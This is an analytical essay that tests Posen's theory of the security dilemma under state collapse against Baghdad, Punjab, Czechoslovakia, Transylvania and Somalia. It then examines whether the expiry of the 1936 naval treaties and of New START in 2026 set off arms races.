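Iraq Body Count's figures fell steeply between August and September 2007, but this is weak evidence that al-Sadr's ceasefire reduced the violence. The August total included more than 500 people who died in a bombing at Sinjar, where al-Sadr had no fighters. Excluding that attack, deaths fell more slowly after the ceasefire than in the month before it. Al-Sadr may also have called the ceasefire partly because American troops no longer had to fight most Sunnis and could attack his men instead.

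Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, examined the coalition's incident records and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If so, the reinforcements deserve less credit, and the timing fits the cleansing thesis a little better, since much of northern Baghdad had already separated by then. But an earlier peak would not explain why the Mahdi Army kept advancing into Sunni districts. The blog Musings on Iraq challenges that part of the account in its *Critique of "Testing The Surge"* (2012), which argues that "Testing The Surge" wrongly treats the fighting in Baghdad as an unrelenting battle over territory.

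Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who both worked in Anbar during the surge, raise the objection that matters most for Posen's theory. Writing in the same exchange as Hagan and colleagues, they say that *Testing the Surge* misstates Kaufmann. He claimed only that separation makes defensible borders possible, they argue, not that violence ends on its own when neighbourhoods separate. In their view, the Sons of Iraq supplied the defence once Sunnis who were losing Baghdad had a line they could defend and the Americans were willing to help them.

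Some evidence from the city supports them. During the surge, American troops put up miles of 12-foot concrete walls around Adhamiyah, which Hagan and colleagues describe as one of the few Sunni neighbourhoods to survive in eastern Baghdad. Walls worked less well around Sheikh Omar, another Sunni neighbourhood, where the two sides fought across the market that divided it from the Shia streets to the south.

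This defence of Kaufmann makes his claim impossible to disprove if an enclave counts as defensible only when it survives. A fair test requires judging the enclave beforehand, and a continuous area with 1.5 million inhabitants would have looked defensible to most people in early 2006. But it lacked an organised force that could stop the Mahdi Army. Separation does not create such a force, though it may make an existing one more effective.

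### The state as the greatest threat

The political scientist Stephen Saideman thinks Posen misidentified the source of the danger. On the blog Duck of Minerva, he contrasts Posen's military security dilemma with his own version, in which ethnic groups compete for control of the government rather than for streets and villages. The state has most of the means of coercion, and governments commit most genocides, so no group can feel safe while a rival controls the police and the army. Saideman also doubts that mixed settlement encourages attack. People who live scattered among their rivals have a lot to lose, which may deter them, while a concentrated group can be aggressive at less risk.

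Iraq's interior ministry fits his argument well. In 2005 a Shia-led government took office after an election that most Sunnis had boycotted. Bayan Jabr, whose party had its own militia, the Badr Organisation, became interior minister, and Badr men joined the ministry's police commandos. That November, American soldiers found about 170 prisoners in a secret ministry jail in Baghdad. Most were Sunni, and many had been starved or tortured. An article in Middle East Quarterly describes Shia death squads gaining more control over the security forces over the next few years, while tens of thousands of Iraqis died in sectarian violence. In September 2007 a commission appointed by the US Congress concluded that the National Police, which the ministry ran, was "not viable in its current form".

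A Sunni driver who met men in police uniform at a checkpoint was therefore living under an authority rather than in simple anarchy, and that authority was one of the things he had most reason to fear. The Sons of Iraq accordingly signed their contracts with American soldiers rather than with the Iraqi government, and according to Biddle and colleagues, many of their leaders asked American commanders to keep Iraqi forces out of their areas.

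The same reasoning explains why Shia parties wanted the ministry so badly. Saddam Hussein's security forces had killed Shias in huge numbers, especially after the uprising of 1991, and anyone who remembered that had reason to keep any Sunni party from controlling the police again. Posen's idea of indistinguishability applies to police as much as to rifles or tanks, because a police force that can protect Shias from car bombs can also round up Sunnis. A police force is also harder to divide than a fleet, so each side could feel safe only if it controlled the police itself or if somebody both sides trusted did.

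Saideman goes too far, though, when he takes *Testing the Surge* as proof that mixing had nothing to do with the violence. The Mahdi Army began its campaign in mixed districts, and its men took streets and apartment blocks as well as government jobs. Its worst Shia rival, Badr, already controlled the interior ministry. The competition for territory and the competition for government posts seem to have reinforced each other, since a militia with men in the police could clear a neighbourhood more easily, and controlling neighbourhoods gave its leaders more political influence. Dissolving the old army contributed to both, because it left the streets unguarded and gave the parties a new police force to fill with their own men.

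### Punjab when the British left

People in Punjab knew in advance when British rule would end. In February 1947 the British government announced that it would leave India by June 1948. In early June 1947 the last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, accepted a plan to divide the country and moved the date forward to 15 August, which left about ten weeks. Muslims made up a little over half of Punjab's population, and most of the rest were Hindus or Sikhs. The new border would run through the middle of the province, but officials did not publish the exact line until 17 August, two days after independence. Until then, many villagers did not know which country they would live in.

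The violence began before the British left. Punjab's coalition government fell in March, and Muslim crowds then killed large numbers of Sikhs and Hindus around Rawalpindi. This fits Lake and Rothchild's argument that people who expect to lose protection begin to act before they lose it.

The Indian army might have kept the peace, but its commanders were dividing it during the same weeks. About two-thirds was to go to India and one-third to Pakistan. Many regiments had companies of different religions and had to exchange them, sending Muslim companies to Pakistan and Hindu and Sikh companies to India. British units were going home, and their commanders did not intend to use them in fighting between Indians.

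The authorities set up the Punjab Boundary Force for the border districts on 1 August under a British officer, Major-General Thomas Rees. Historians put its strength at no more than about 25,000 men, or roughly one soldier for every 600 people in the twelve districts it covered. Its soldiers came from the communities that were killing each other, and politicians on each side accused it of favouring the other. India and Pakistan abolished it after a month.

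The force also faced unusually capable opponents. Punjab had supplied a large share of the men who fought for Britain in the Second World War, and most had since returned home. An account quoted in Punjab Partition's *combat experience and ethnic cleansing* describes counterattacks on the force in many places, apparently by "experts" who had once belonged to the same army. Former soldiers knew how to use modern weapons, plan a raid and overcome a village's defences. They could also organise and guard long columns of refugees.

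By 1951 almost no Muslims remained in Indian Punjab, and almost no Hindus or Sikhs in West Pakistan. VoxDev's *Drawing the line* notes that minorities shrank much less in the east, where the new border divided Bengal. Bengal's population was also mixed, and the British left it on the same day, so mixed settlement and the loss of a protector cannot explain the difference. The army had recruited very few Bengalis, so military experience is a plausible part of the explanation, although the two provinces differed in many other ways.

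### Veterans and ethnic cleansing

Jha and Wilkinson (2012), in *Does Combat Experience Foster Organizational Skill?*, looked for a comparison with fewer such differences. The army preferred certain communities, which may have been more cohesive or prosperous to begin with, so comparing districts with many veterans to districts with few would be misleading. Jha and Wilkinson instead relied on the arbitrary way the wartime army assigned troops to combat. Two districts might have sent similar men to the same army, but one district's soldiers could spend months fighting the Japanese in Burma while the other's guarded a quiet garrison. If conditions at home had no influence on these postings, a later difference between the districts probably reflects the men's combat experience.

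Jha and Wilkinson found that in mixed districts whose veterans had seen more combat, more of the minority was driven out and more people from the majority's community moved in, but fewer people died relative to the number who left. They think the veterans had learned to organise and make believable threats, so people fled before the attackers had killed many of them. If the war had only made veterans more brutal, deaths should have gone up. Veterans who escorted refugees may also have kept deaths down.

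There was also less cleansing in districts where minorities themselves had more combat experience, and in those where the two groups did different kinds of work and needed each other, as a moneylender and a farmer might. Neither result follows from where the groups lived, and the second has little to do with military strength.

The design assumes that battalions were sent into combat arbitrarily, which may not be true. Commanders may have sent their best battalions to fight, and those battalions may have come from districts where people already worked well together. Combat experience would then partly measure the solidarity that Posen calls "groupness". District-level figures also don't show who led the attacks, and veterans were not the only trained fighters in Punjab. Several Sikh princes had their own armies, and some of their soldiers took part in the massacres. The effect may be smaller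 elsewhere, because few societies that lose their government have just had so many men return from a world war.

### Strength that protected the weaker side

Both studies support Posen's claim that fighting ability matters a great deal once protection is gone. In each place, a well-organised force decided which neighbourhoods or districts lost their minorities. But this ability did not come mainly from solidarity. Punjab's veterans had trained in a religiously mixed imperial army, and the Mahdi Army kept advancing while al-Sadr was losing control of its factions. Training and organisation may be a better measure of fighting ability than cohesion, and analysts can at least check them before the fighting starts.

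The attackers also seem to have wanted more than safety. Jha and Wilkinson interpret the expulsions and the settlement of newcomers as ways to gain political control, which is closer to Saideman's argument than to Posen's. The Mahdi Army's squatters served a similar purpose, though a frightened militia might also want its own people living on a street it had just taken.

The evidence on weaker groups is the biggest difficulty for Posen's account, in which a group that becomes stronger frightens its neighbours and makes an attack more likely. Minorities with more combat experience suffered less cleansing in Punjab. In Iraq, violence fell while the Americans were putting 100,000 mostly Sunni guards, many of them former insurgents, on the payroll. The guards alarmed the Shia-led government, but the Mahdi Army called a ceasefire instead of attacking them. Neither study measured fear, so the spiral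 Posen describes may still have occurred earlier in both conflicts. But strength on the weaker side seems to have deterred or defeated more attacks than it provoked, which supports his own suggestion that outsiders might arm the side in danger.

In Iraq this also depended on the American troops who acted as a buffer between the guards and everyone else. The Iraqi government began to take over the guards' pay in late 2008, but many never received the government jobs it had promised. The last American troops of the occupation left in December 2011. In 2014 the Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaida in Iraq, captured Mosul and much of Sunni Iraq, and Shia militias mobilised again to fight it.

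## Breakdowns that did not follow the pattern

Croatia, Baghdad and Punjab are well known because so many people died there, which makes them a biased sample. Mixed towns, weak governments and bitter memories preceded the violence in all three, but these conditions are also common in places where no war followed. A theory of why collapse leads to war also has to explain why some collapses are peaceful.

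### How seldom neighbours fight

*Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin, 1996) estimated how rare violence between ethnic groups was in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 1979, when many groups lived in new and mostly weak states. There were about five recorded outbreaks for every 10,000 that would have occurred if every pair of neighbouring groups had fought every year. The records surely miss many small clashes, but even if they miss nine out of ten, an average pair was at peace more than 99% of the time.

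Conflict looks more common when counted another way. According to Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 14% of the world's 709 ethnic groups have been involved in ethnic rebellions since the Second World War. But that figure covers several decades and counts groups that fought a government rather than each other.

Neither figure refutes Posen, who claimed only that a collapse makes fighting more likely. Testing that claim would require a full list of collapses, including peaceful ones. Such a list is hard to compile because people seldom call a change of regime a collapse unless fighting follows.

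The reasons for peace matter more to Posen's theory than its exact rate. Fearon and Laitin argue that institutions, many of them informal, usually stop quarrels between individuals from spreading to their groups. In some places people hold back because they expect any fight to spread. In others each group punishes its own offenders, whom it can identify more easily than outsiders can, and the other group lets it do so. The second arrangement depends on solidarity, which Posen treats mainly as a source of alarm. But the elders of a cohesive group can also punish a murderer before his victim's relatives take revenge. They don't need a government to do this, so the arrangement could survive the government's collapse.

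### Czechoslovakia divides its army

Czechoslovakia broke up 18 months after Yugoslavia began to, and it had a large army to divide. In the elections of June 1992, Václav Klaus won in the Czech lands on a programme of rapid privatisation, while Vladimír Mečiar won in Slovakia by promising it more independence. The two men agreed to dissolve the federation at the end of the year, without a referendum.

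Rašek and Gavlas (2013) describe in *Rozdělení armády* ("The Division of the Army") how officials split Czechoslovakia's armed forces, whose property was worth 418 billion crowns. They used a ratio of two to one, which matched the Czech and Slovak populations. In October 1992 only 27.9% of the army's personnel were in Slovakia, less than the third it was due under the ratio. From that month new conscripts served in their own republic. Career soldiers could choose either army if they took that republic's citizenship.

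Military planners expected trouble over this choice. Almost 8,700 Slovak professional soldiers were serving in the Czech lands and about 2,600 Czechs in Slovakia, and more than a quarter of the professional soldiers' marriages were mixed. But Rašek and Gavlas report that by 1 January 1993 only 778 Slovaks had transferred to the Slovak army and 217 Czechs to the Czech one.

The two governments then applied the same ratio to the limits they had inherited under a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Their agreement of 12 January 1993, which FAS has published, allowed the Czech Republic up to 957 tanks and 230 combat aircraft, and Slovakia up to 478 and 115. Each country needed the other's consent to raise its limits, and a cut by one gave the other no right to expand. The two countries had more tanks than the treaty allowed and had to get rid of at least 1,269 between them, so they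 did not face the scarcity that Posen expected to lead groups to raid depots.

Most of Posen's other danger signs were also missing. Czechs and Slovaks had quarrelled for decades but had no memory of massacring each other. No armed bands had formed, and neither people had a large, exposed minority on the other side of the new border. The Czechs' advantage came from having twice the population and would not fade quickly, so they had no reason to hurry. Czechoslovakia is consistent with Posen's argument but is an easy test of it, because almost every condition favoured peace.

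The case also lacked the condition his argument starts from, because Czechs and Slovaks never had to provide for their own security. The federal defence ministry and general staff ran the division under civilian control until the new commands were ready. They suspended all but short reserve exercises, which removed one kind of mobilisation that the other side could have misread as a threat. The government also prepared measures against an unplanned, unconstitutional break-up. Slovakia had to build a defence ministry from scratch and lacked 91 military specialisms, and these weaknesses might have frightened it if the old authority had disappeared without a handover.

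Czechia and Slovakia remain at peace despite poor relations. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) describes those relations as among the worst since 1993, but the quarrel is political and neither country treats the other as a military threat.

### Why two federations ended quietly

Bunce (1999), in *Peaceful versus Violent State Dismemberment*, doubts that settlement patterns explain much. About 25 million Russians lived outside Russia when the Soviet Union ended, so by that explanation its breakup should have been at least as dangerous as Yugoslavia's. She argues that differences in communist-era institutions mattered more.

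Yugoslavia differed from Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union partly in its army, which had intervened in domestic politics for 20 years and saw itself as the defender of both socialism and the state. The Czechoslovak army stayed out of politics, and the Soviet army mostly stayed out. Yugoslavia was also much more decentralised than the other two federations. Serbia had a full set of republican institutions but only one vote among many in the federation, so its leaders had both grievances and the means to act on them. Russians and Czechs, by contrast, dominated their federations but had few institutions of their own.

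This affected what each leader would accept if the federation failed. Klaus and Boris Yeltsin could each take over the central institutions and pursue economic reform in a smaller country. Serbian nationalists saw a larger Serbia as the alternative to a centralised Yugoslavia, and they could get it only by taking territory from their neighbours. The Wilson Center's *One Hypothesis on the Different Outcomes of Soviet and Yugoslav State Collapse* also emphasises how differently Russians and Serbs viewed the end of their federations.

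Bunce makes a good case that geography alone does not lead to war. But she has only three countries, and her three institutional factors all divide them the same way, so we cannot tell from the comparison which factor mattered most. She also limits her claim to the formal end of each state, which leaves out Chechnya and the later war between Russia and Ukraine. The Soviet collapse was not peaceful for Armenians and Azeris either. Their war over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian enclave inside Azerbaijan, fits Posen's argument about exposed islands very well.

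### Three days in Târgu Mureș

Transylvania, in Romania, had more of Posen's danger signs than Czechoslovakia did. Romanians and Hungarians had competed over it for centuries, and many Romanian villagers remembered a brutal Hungarian occupation during the Second World War. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator who had suppressed Hungarian schools, fell from power in December 1989. By then, the Hungarian share of the population in the city of Târgu Mureș had dropped from almost 75% in 1948 to about half.

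*Misperception and ethnic conflict* (Roe 2002) follows the dispute from January 1990, when the provisional government proposed to restore teaching in Hungarian. Hungarians began to separate the schools at once, and some Romanian pupils had to leave their buildings. Hungarians wanted the schools to preserve their culture, but many Romanians saw them as a step towards losing Transylvania. On 8 February about 5,000 Romanians rallied in the city, and two days later tens of thousands of Hungarians marched there and in other towns. Street fighting began after Hungarians celebrated a national anniversary on 15 March.

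On 19 March Romanian villagers arrived by bus, mobilised mainly by the nationalist organisation Vatra Românească. A priest in one village had told people to go and stop the Hungarians from taking Transylvania away. The next day around 5,000 Hungarians faced 2,000 Romanians across a thin police line in the main square. The clashes killed six people and seriously injured between 250 and 300.

Roe sees this as a spiral over identity, the kind he had earlier called a societal security dilemma. In his view, Posen's focus on military power misses it because neither side had been arming. He argues that Romanians misread their neighbours, since the main Hungarian party had repeatedly promised to respect Romania's borders. Those promises are weak evidence, because a party that secretly wanted to secede might have made them too. The Hungarian party's later conduct is more convincing. It became the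 second-largest party in parliament after the May 1990 elections, according to the magazine Itt-Ott (1992), and joined the government in 1996.

Roe explains how the violence began better than why it stopped. It may have stopped partly because the crowds were poorly armed. *Transylvania Tangle*, an eyewitness account in the Wilson Quarterly, describes false rumours of murdered children and burned villages, much like those that spread around Vukovar, but the crowds fought with clubs, pipes and bottles. Unlike the two sides in Croatia, neither community in Târgu Mureș had an armed force of its own, and Hungary did not supply one. Romania's army was slow to act, but it still answered to a single government and eventually restored order. This suggests that fear and misperception can cause a riot while the state is weak, but a war also needs organised forces and a supply of weapons.

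### Somalia and the threat from the state

Orchard (2004) argues in *The State as Villain* that Posen's theory explains little of what happened in Somalia because President Siad Barre's own regime caused the collapse. Somalia seems at first to be a much better example of emerging anarchy because Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991, his army fell apart, and no government replaced him.

Barre had taken power in a coup in 1969. In 1977 he attacked Ethiopia to win the Ogaden, a region where many Somalis live, and lost the war the next year. Some of his officers then attempted a coup, and armed opposition groups formed in the north. Barre came to rely on his own family's clans. He bombed towns, destroyed the reservoirs that hostile clans needed for their herds, and armed loyal clans to fight the others. When rebels from the Isaaq clan captured the northern city of Hargeisa in 1988, his forces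 destroyed it with aircraft and artillery. American aid of about $100 million a year had helped keep him in power, but by 1990 foreign aid had almost stopped.

Orchard describes this as an "insecurity dilemma", a term he takes from the political scientist Brian Job. A regime with little popular support sees opposition as a threat to its survival and uses force because it lacks the institutions to respond in other ways. Repression then creates more opponents. This resembles Saideman's argument that the state is the greatest threat to the groups inside it, but here the rulers are also afraid. Somali clans had to protect themselves from their government for more than a decade before it collapsed.

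This is a serious objection to Posen, who says very little about why authorities fall. But Orchard goes too far in dismissing his theory, which is about what happens after they fall. After Barre fled, clans that had stayed out of the fighting formed factions to secure their own territory, as Posen would expect. Barre had already supplied many of the weapons and grievances, so it is hard to say how much of the later violence came from the power vacuum.

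Somalia's north-west declared independence as Somaliland in 1991. Clans fought there too, but their elders negotiated settlements that largely held. Their success fits Fearon and Laitin's account of groups that restrain their own members, and it shows that the loss of a government need not lead to years of war.

### Exclusion from power

Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, also think Posen neglects the state, and they support this with worldwide data. With the help of nearly 100 experts, they recorded how much executive power the leaders of each politically relevant ethnic group held between 1946 and 2005. The data cover 29,519 group-years (one group for one year) and include 146 cases in which a group became involved in a new ethnic conflict.

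Conflict began in 0.66% of the years in which a group was excluded from central power, compared with 0.23% for groups that had a share of it. The rate was 0.93% for groups that faced active discrimination. Excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel at every level of national income. A recent loss of power raised the risk to about five times that of an included group.

Cederman and colleagues attribute this last result to resentment. Fearon's commitment problem could explain it equally well, since a group that has just lost power may expect to grow weaker still. The Krajina Serbs had both motives in 1990.

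These figures show that ethnic war can happen without collapse, since many groups rebelled against governments that still functioned, but not that collapse is harmless. A group can be excluded only if there is a government to exclude it. The data also cover only fighting that involves government troops or army factions and kills at least 25 people in a year, so they leave out communal riots such as the one in Târgu Mureș. They do not count clans as ethnic groups, so they are a poor guide to Somalia. Cederman and colleagues suggest that without a state, groups may fight over land or local dominance but will not have a full civil war. This is partly a matter of definition, and communal violence can still be very deadly, as it was in Punjab.

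Including everyone does not remove the danger either. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that infighting becomes more likely when many competing elites share power. Governments may exclude the groups they already expect to rebel, which would make exclusion look more harmful than it is. Even so, far more cases support the link between exclusion and rebellion than support any finding about collapse.

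### When collapse stays peaceful

The evidence supports some conditions for a peaceful collapse much better than others. The table cannot show how much each condition contributes because they overlap. For example, an army that stays under one command can keep its weapons away from militias.

| Condition | Support | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| No group is shut out of power or has just lost it | Strong for rebellion, indirect for collapse | Worldwide data over 60 years, but they require a state |
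| The army stays under one civilian authority and out of politics | Moderate | Fits Czechoslovakia and, in reverse, Yugoslavia, but much else differed |
| Nobody arms militias or civilians | Moderate | Separates Târgu Mureș from Croatia, and Barre did the opposite in Somalia |
| The strongest group can get what it wants within existing borders | Moderate | Fits Bunce's three federations, but leaders' aims are easier to identify afterwards |
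| The old authority divides its assets by an agreed rule before it ends | Limited | Czechoslovakia is the clearest case, and little else there pointed to war |
| Groups restrain their own members | Limited | Fits Somaliland and could explain why violence is rare, but has few direct tests after a collapse |
| Few people are left on the wrong side of a new border | Weak as a general rule | Fits Czechoslovakia, but not the Soviet Union's largely peaceful end |

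## Arms-limitation treaties that ended in 1936 and 2026

When an arms-limitation treaty ends, its members lose a cap on what their rivals may build and often lose information about what those rivals already have. They do not lose a government that was supposed to protect them, as people did in Croatia, Punjab and Somalia. Even under the treaty, the members were in anarchy, with armed forces of their own and no protection from the treaty itself, so its end cannot create emerging anarchy in Posen's sense.

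The naval treaties that expired in 1936 and New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, help test whether the end of treaty limits is enough by itself to set off a scramble, meaning a rush by several former members to build or seize what the treaty had limited. These treaties left their members heavily armed, so they are a poor guide to rearmament after total disarmament.

### The Washington and London limits

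In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that stopped a battleship race between the first three. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. Aircraft carriers had their own caps in the same ratio. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies soon began competing to build them.

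The treaty also barred the three Pacific powers from adding fortifications at many of their island bases, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Without fortified bases, no fleet could easily fight near another's home waters. In Jervis's terms, the treaty gave defence an advantage as well as limiting forces, and that advantage was the closest the treaty came to protecting anyone.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt in battleship building until the end of 1936 and capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan. It allowed Japan 12 heavy cruisers to America's 18, and equality in submarines. Many Japanese officers found these terms humiliating because they believed Japan needed 70% of American strength to defend itself. An ultranationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the treaty, and in 1933 and 1934 the navy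 minister forced out many of the admirals who had supported it.

The Washington treaty allowed any member to end the whole system at the close of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Otherwise the limits would continue until a member ended them. Japan's ambassador delivered the notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for the earliest possible exit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), which surveys treaty exits for lessons about AI, places this notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was less than 13 years old. Japan had asked for equality with the two largest navies and did not get it. It walked out of a further conference in London in January 1936, and both treaties' limits expired on 31 December that year.

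### Whether the end of the limits caused the race

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept under the 1922 treaty | 22 | 18 | 10 |
| Capital ships at the end of 1936 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Battleships begun, 1937–1939 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Capital ships on 7 December 1941 | 15 | 17 | 10 |
| Aircraft carriers at the end of 1936 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Aircraft carriers on 7 December 1941 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

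The carrier figures exclude small escort carriers. Britain's 1941 totals would have been higher if it had not lost three capital ships and three carriers in the war against Germany and Italy.

The best evidence that the treaties' expiry caused the race is that Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to. But it had ordered them the previous summer and was worried about Europe as well as Japan. Italy had started two large battleships in 1934, using tonnage the treaties still allowed it. Germany, which had never belonged to the system, began the *Bismarck* in July 1936. The largest American programme came in July 1940, when Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70% after Germany had defeated France. The treaty limits would have prohibited this expansion, but their end otherwise had little to do with it.

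Japan had ambitions to expand while the treaty still limited its navy. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and in October 1934, before Japan gave notice, its naval staff asked for designs for a battleship far larger than the treaty allowed. This became the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons. Japan left the system largely because it already wanted such ships, and its navy had more or less made the decision by the time of the notice.

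The limits had also, to some extent, stored up a surge in shipbuilding. Under the original Washington schedule, Britain and the United States would have begun replacing their old battleships in 1931. The 1930 treaty postponed this, so several years of replacements fell due together. The American fleet was also well below its treaty limits when Congress decided in March 1934 to build up to them. But the long halt had also reduced the capacity to build. Britain could make so little heavy armour that it had to buy some from Czechoslovakia. As the table indicates, battle fleets grew slowly, since a battleship took about four years to build. Japan's battle fleet gained only one ship in five years, an old one that Japan had disarmed under the 1930 treaty and then rearmed.

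Existing ambitions therefore explain the naval race best, though the postponed replacement of old ships explains some of its timing. The treaties had to expire for the race to happen, but their expiry was only a weak cause. If Japan had wanted only safety, it would have had good reasons to stay, since the ratio limited the navy of the United States, which had a far larger economy. The United States made little use of its new freedom to fortify the Pacific, and in 1939 the House of Representatives voted down money for a harbour at Guam.

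The end of the limits did help to open one of Posen's windows, but not until nearly five years later. In 1941 Japan's naval staff put its fleet at about 70% of America's strength, and expected this to fall to about 30% by 1944 as the ships America had ordered in 1940 entered service. Together with the American oil embargo, that forecast was a reason for Japan to attack early, much as Posen describes preventive war.

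### What New START capped and how each side checked

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The last limit was meant to prevent a breakout, in which one side would keep spare launchers and quickly put them into service. The treaty did not cap stored warheads or shorter-range tactical weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

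Satellites can be used to count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile. According to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the treaty therefore provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and data exchanges every six months. Each side also told the other when it moved a weapon. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Arizona Public Radio (2026) that the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications.

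This system broke down well before the caps ended. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. On 21 February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty and would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. It ended its data exchanges and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. Russia could have withdrawn altogether on three months' notice. By suspending the treaty instead, it immediately stopped sharing information about its forces while still promising to respect the limits.

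The last declared figures date from September 2022. Russia then had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the cap, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the American figure as 1,419. The State Department later said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. It thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year, but had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale breach.

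### Words and deployments since February 2026

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea. However, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had sent no formal reply when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a new and better treaty. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, pointed out that the United States had spare nuclear capacity it could use if the president ordered it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then told parliament that Russia would keep to the caps "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. American officials later rejected Putin's offer outright and called New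 START a bad deal.

Each government has since blamed the other. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva told the state outlet Sputnik that the limits had ended because Washington was ready to use its spare capacity (*New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. But Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

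Each side's options without limits are much clearer than its actions so far. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each could add to its existing forces.

| Force | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Several years |
| Submarines | Realistically 400–500 | 200–300 | Many months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |

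Each side could nearly double its deployed arsenal by loading as many warheads as it could, though the federation thinks this highly unlikely. Filling every submarine missile would leave commanders with fewer options for a limited strike, and live weapons on bombers are more exposed to accidents and theft.

There is no public evidence that either side has begun a large increase. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that Russia had about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed in March (*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*) and that the United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed in February (*United States nuclear weapons, 2026*). Both figures are well above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they don't show that either side exceeded it, because the treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, while these estimates include all the weapons stored at bomber bases. The American figure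 also includes tactical bombs in Europe. The estimate of Russia's whole stockpile rose this year, mainly because the American military published new information about it. When Kristensen and colleagues wrote, Russia was still saying that it intended to keep to the limits.

American preparations have been modest too. In March the Air Force tested a land-based missile with two re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* lists similar tests with three re-entry vehicles in 2023 and 2024, and says officials had not announced any decision to put more warheads on missiles in service. Congress had provided $62 million to reopen the four launch tubes that the navy had closed on each missile submarine to comply with New START. But in October Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More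 Adversaries*, still counted 20 of the original 24 tubes working on each boat.

The Pentagon is also revising its nuclear strategy in a way that might weaken the case for a larger strategic force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the revision would put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, a mission that has driven earlier arms races. It would put more weight on tactical weapons, which New START never capped, so competition may move to them, as naval competition moved to cruisers in the 1920s.

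The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) expects Russia and the United States to deploy more nuclear warheads in the coming years, according to defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Russia would probably do this with newer missiles that carry more warheads, and the United States by loading more onto the missiles it has. Americans who favor adding warheads cite China's growing arsenal, which New START did not cover, at least as often as Russia's.

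### How notice and inspections affected behaviour

Neither treaty's end has set off a scramble so far. The naval powers did race to build ships, but they ordered them through their legislatures and shipyards, on a timetable everyone knew two years ahead. Neither treaty had kept weapons in a common store, so no one had anything like a Yugoslav arms depot to seize. Nuclear powers also have less reason to hurry, because their submarines hidden at sea could retaliate even if the other side deployed hundreds more warheads first.

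Ten months is a short time to judge by, though. Ten months after the naval limits ended, Britain had started five battleships, the United States had just started its first and Japan had started none. An observer might then have concluded that Japan had left the treaties for prestige. The nuclear case is somewhat more reassuring after ten months, because bombers could have been loaded with nuclear weapons within weeks.

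Japan's two-year notice gave the others time to negotiate. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France agreed on a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships but not their number. The notice also gave every navy time to prepare designs, so Britain could start building on the first day it was allowed to. This made the arms race more orderly but no less likely. New START's final date was known five years in advance, but the American and Russian governments did little with that time. They planned their new missiles and submarines assuming the limits would last, which is partly why neither was ready to expand quickly.

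The naval treaties relied on declarations and had no inspections. After 1936 Japan stopped declaring its new ships and hid the *Yamato* class behind screens in its shipyards. In February 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan whether it was exceeding the old size limit. Japan refused to say, and the three countries raised their own battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Uncertainty led them to build bigger ships, as the security dilemma predicts, but they still underestimated the size of Japan's. Their suspicion was correct, so this was not merely a spiral caused by states misreading each other.

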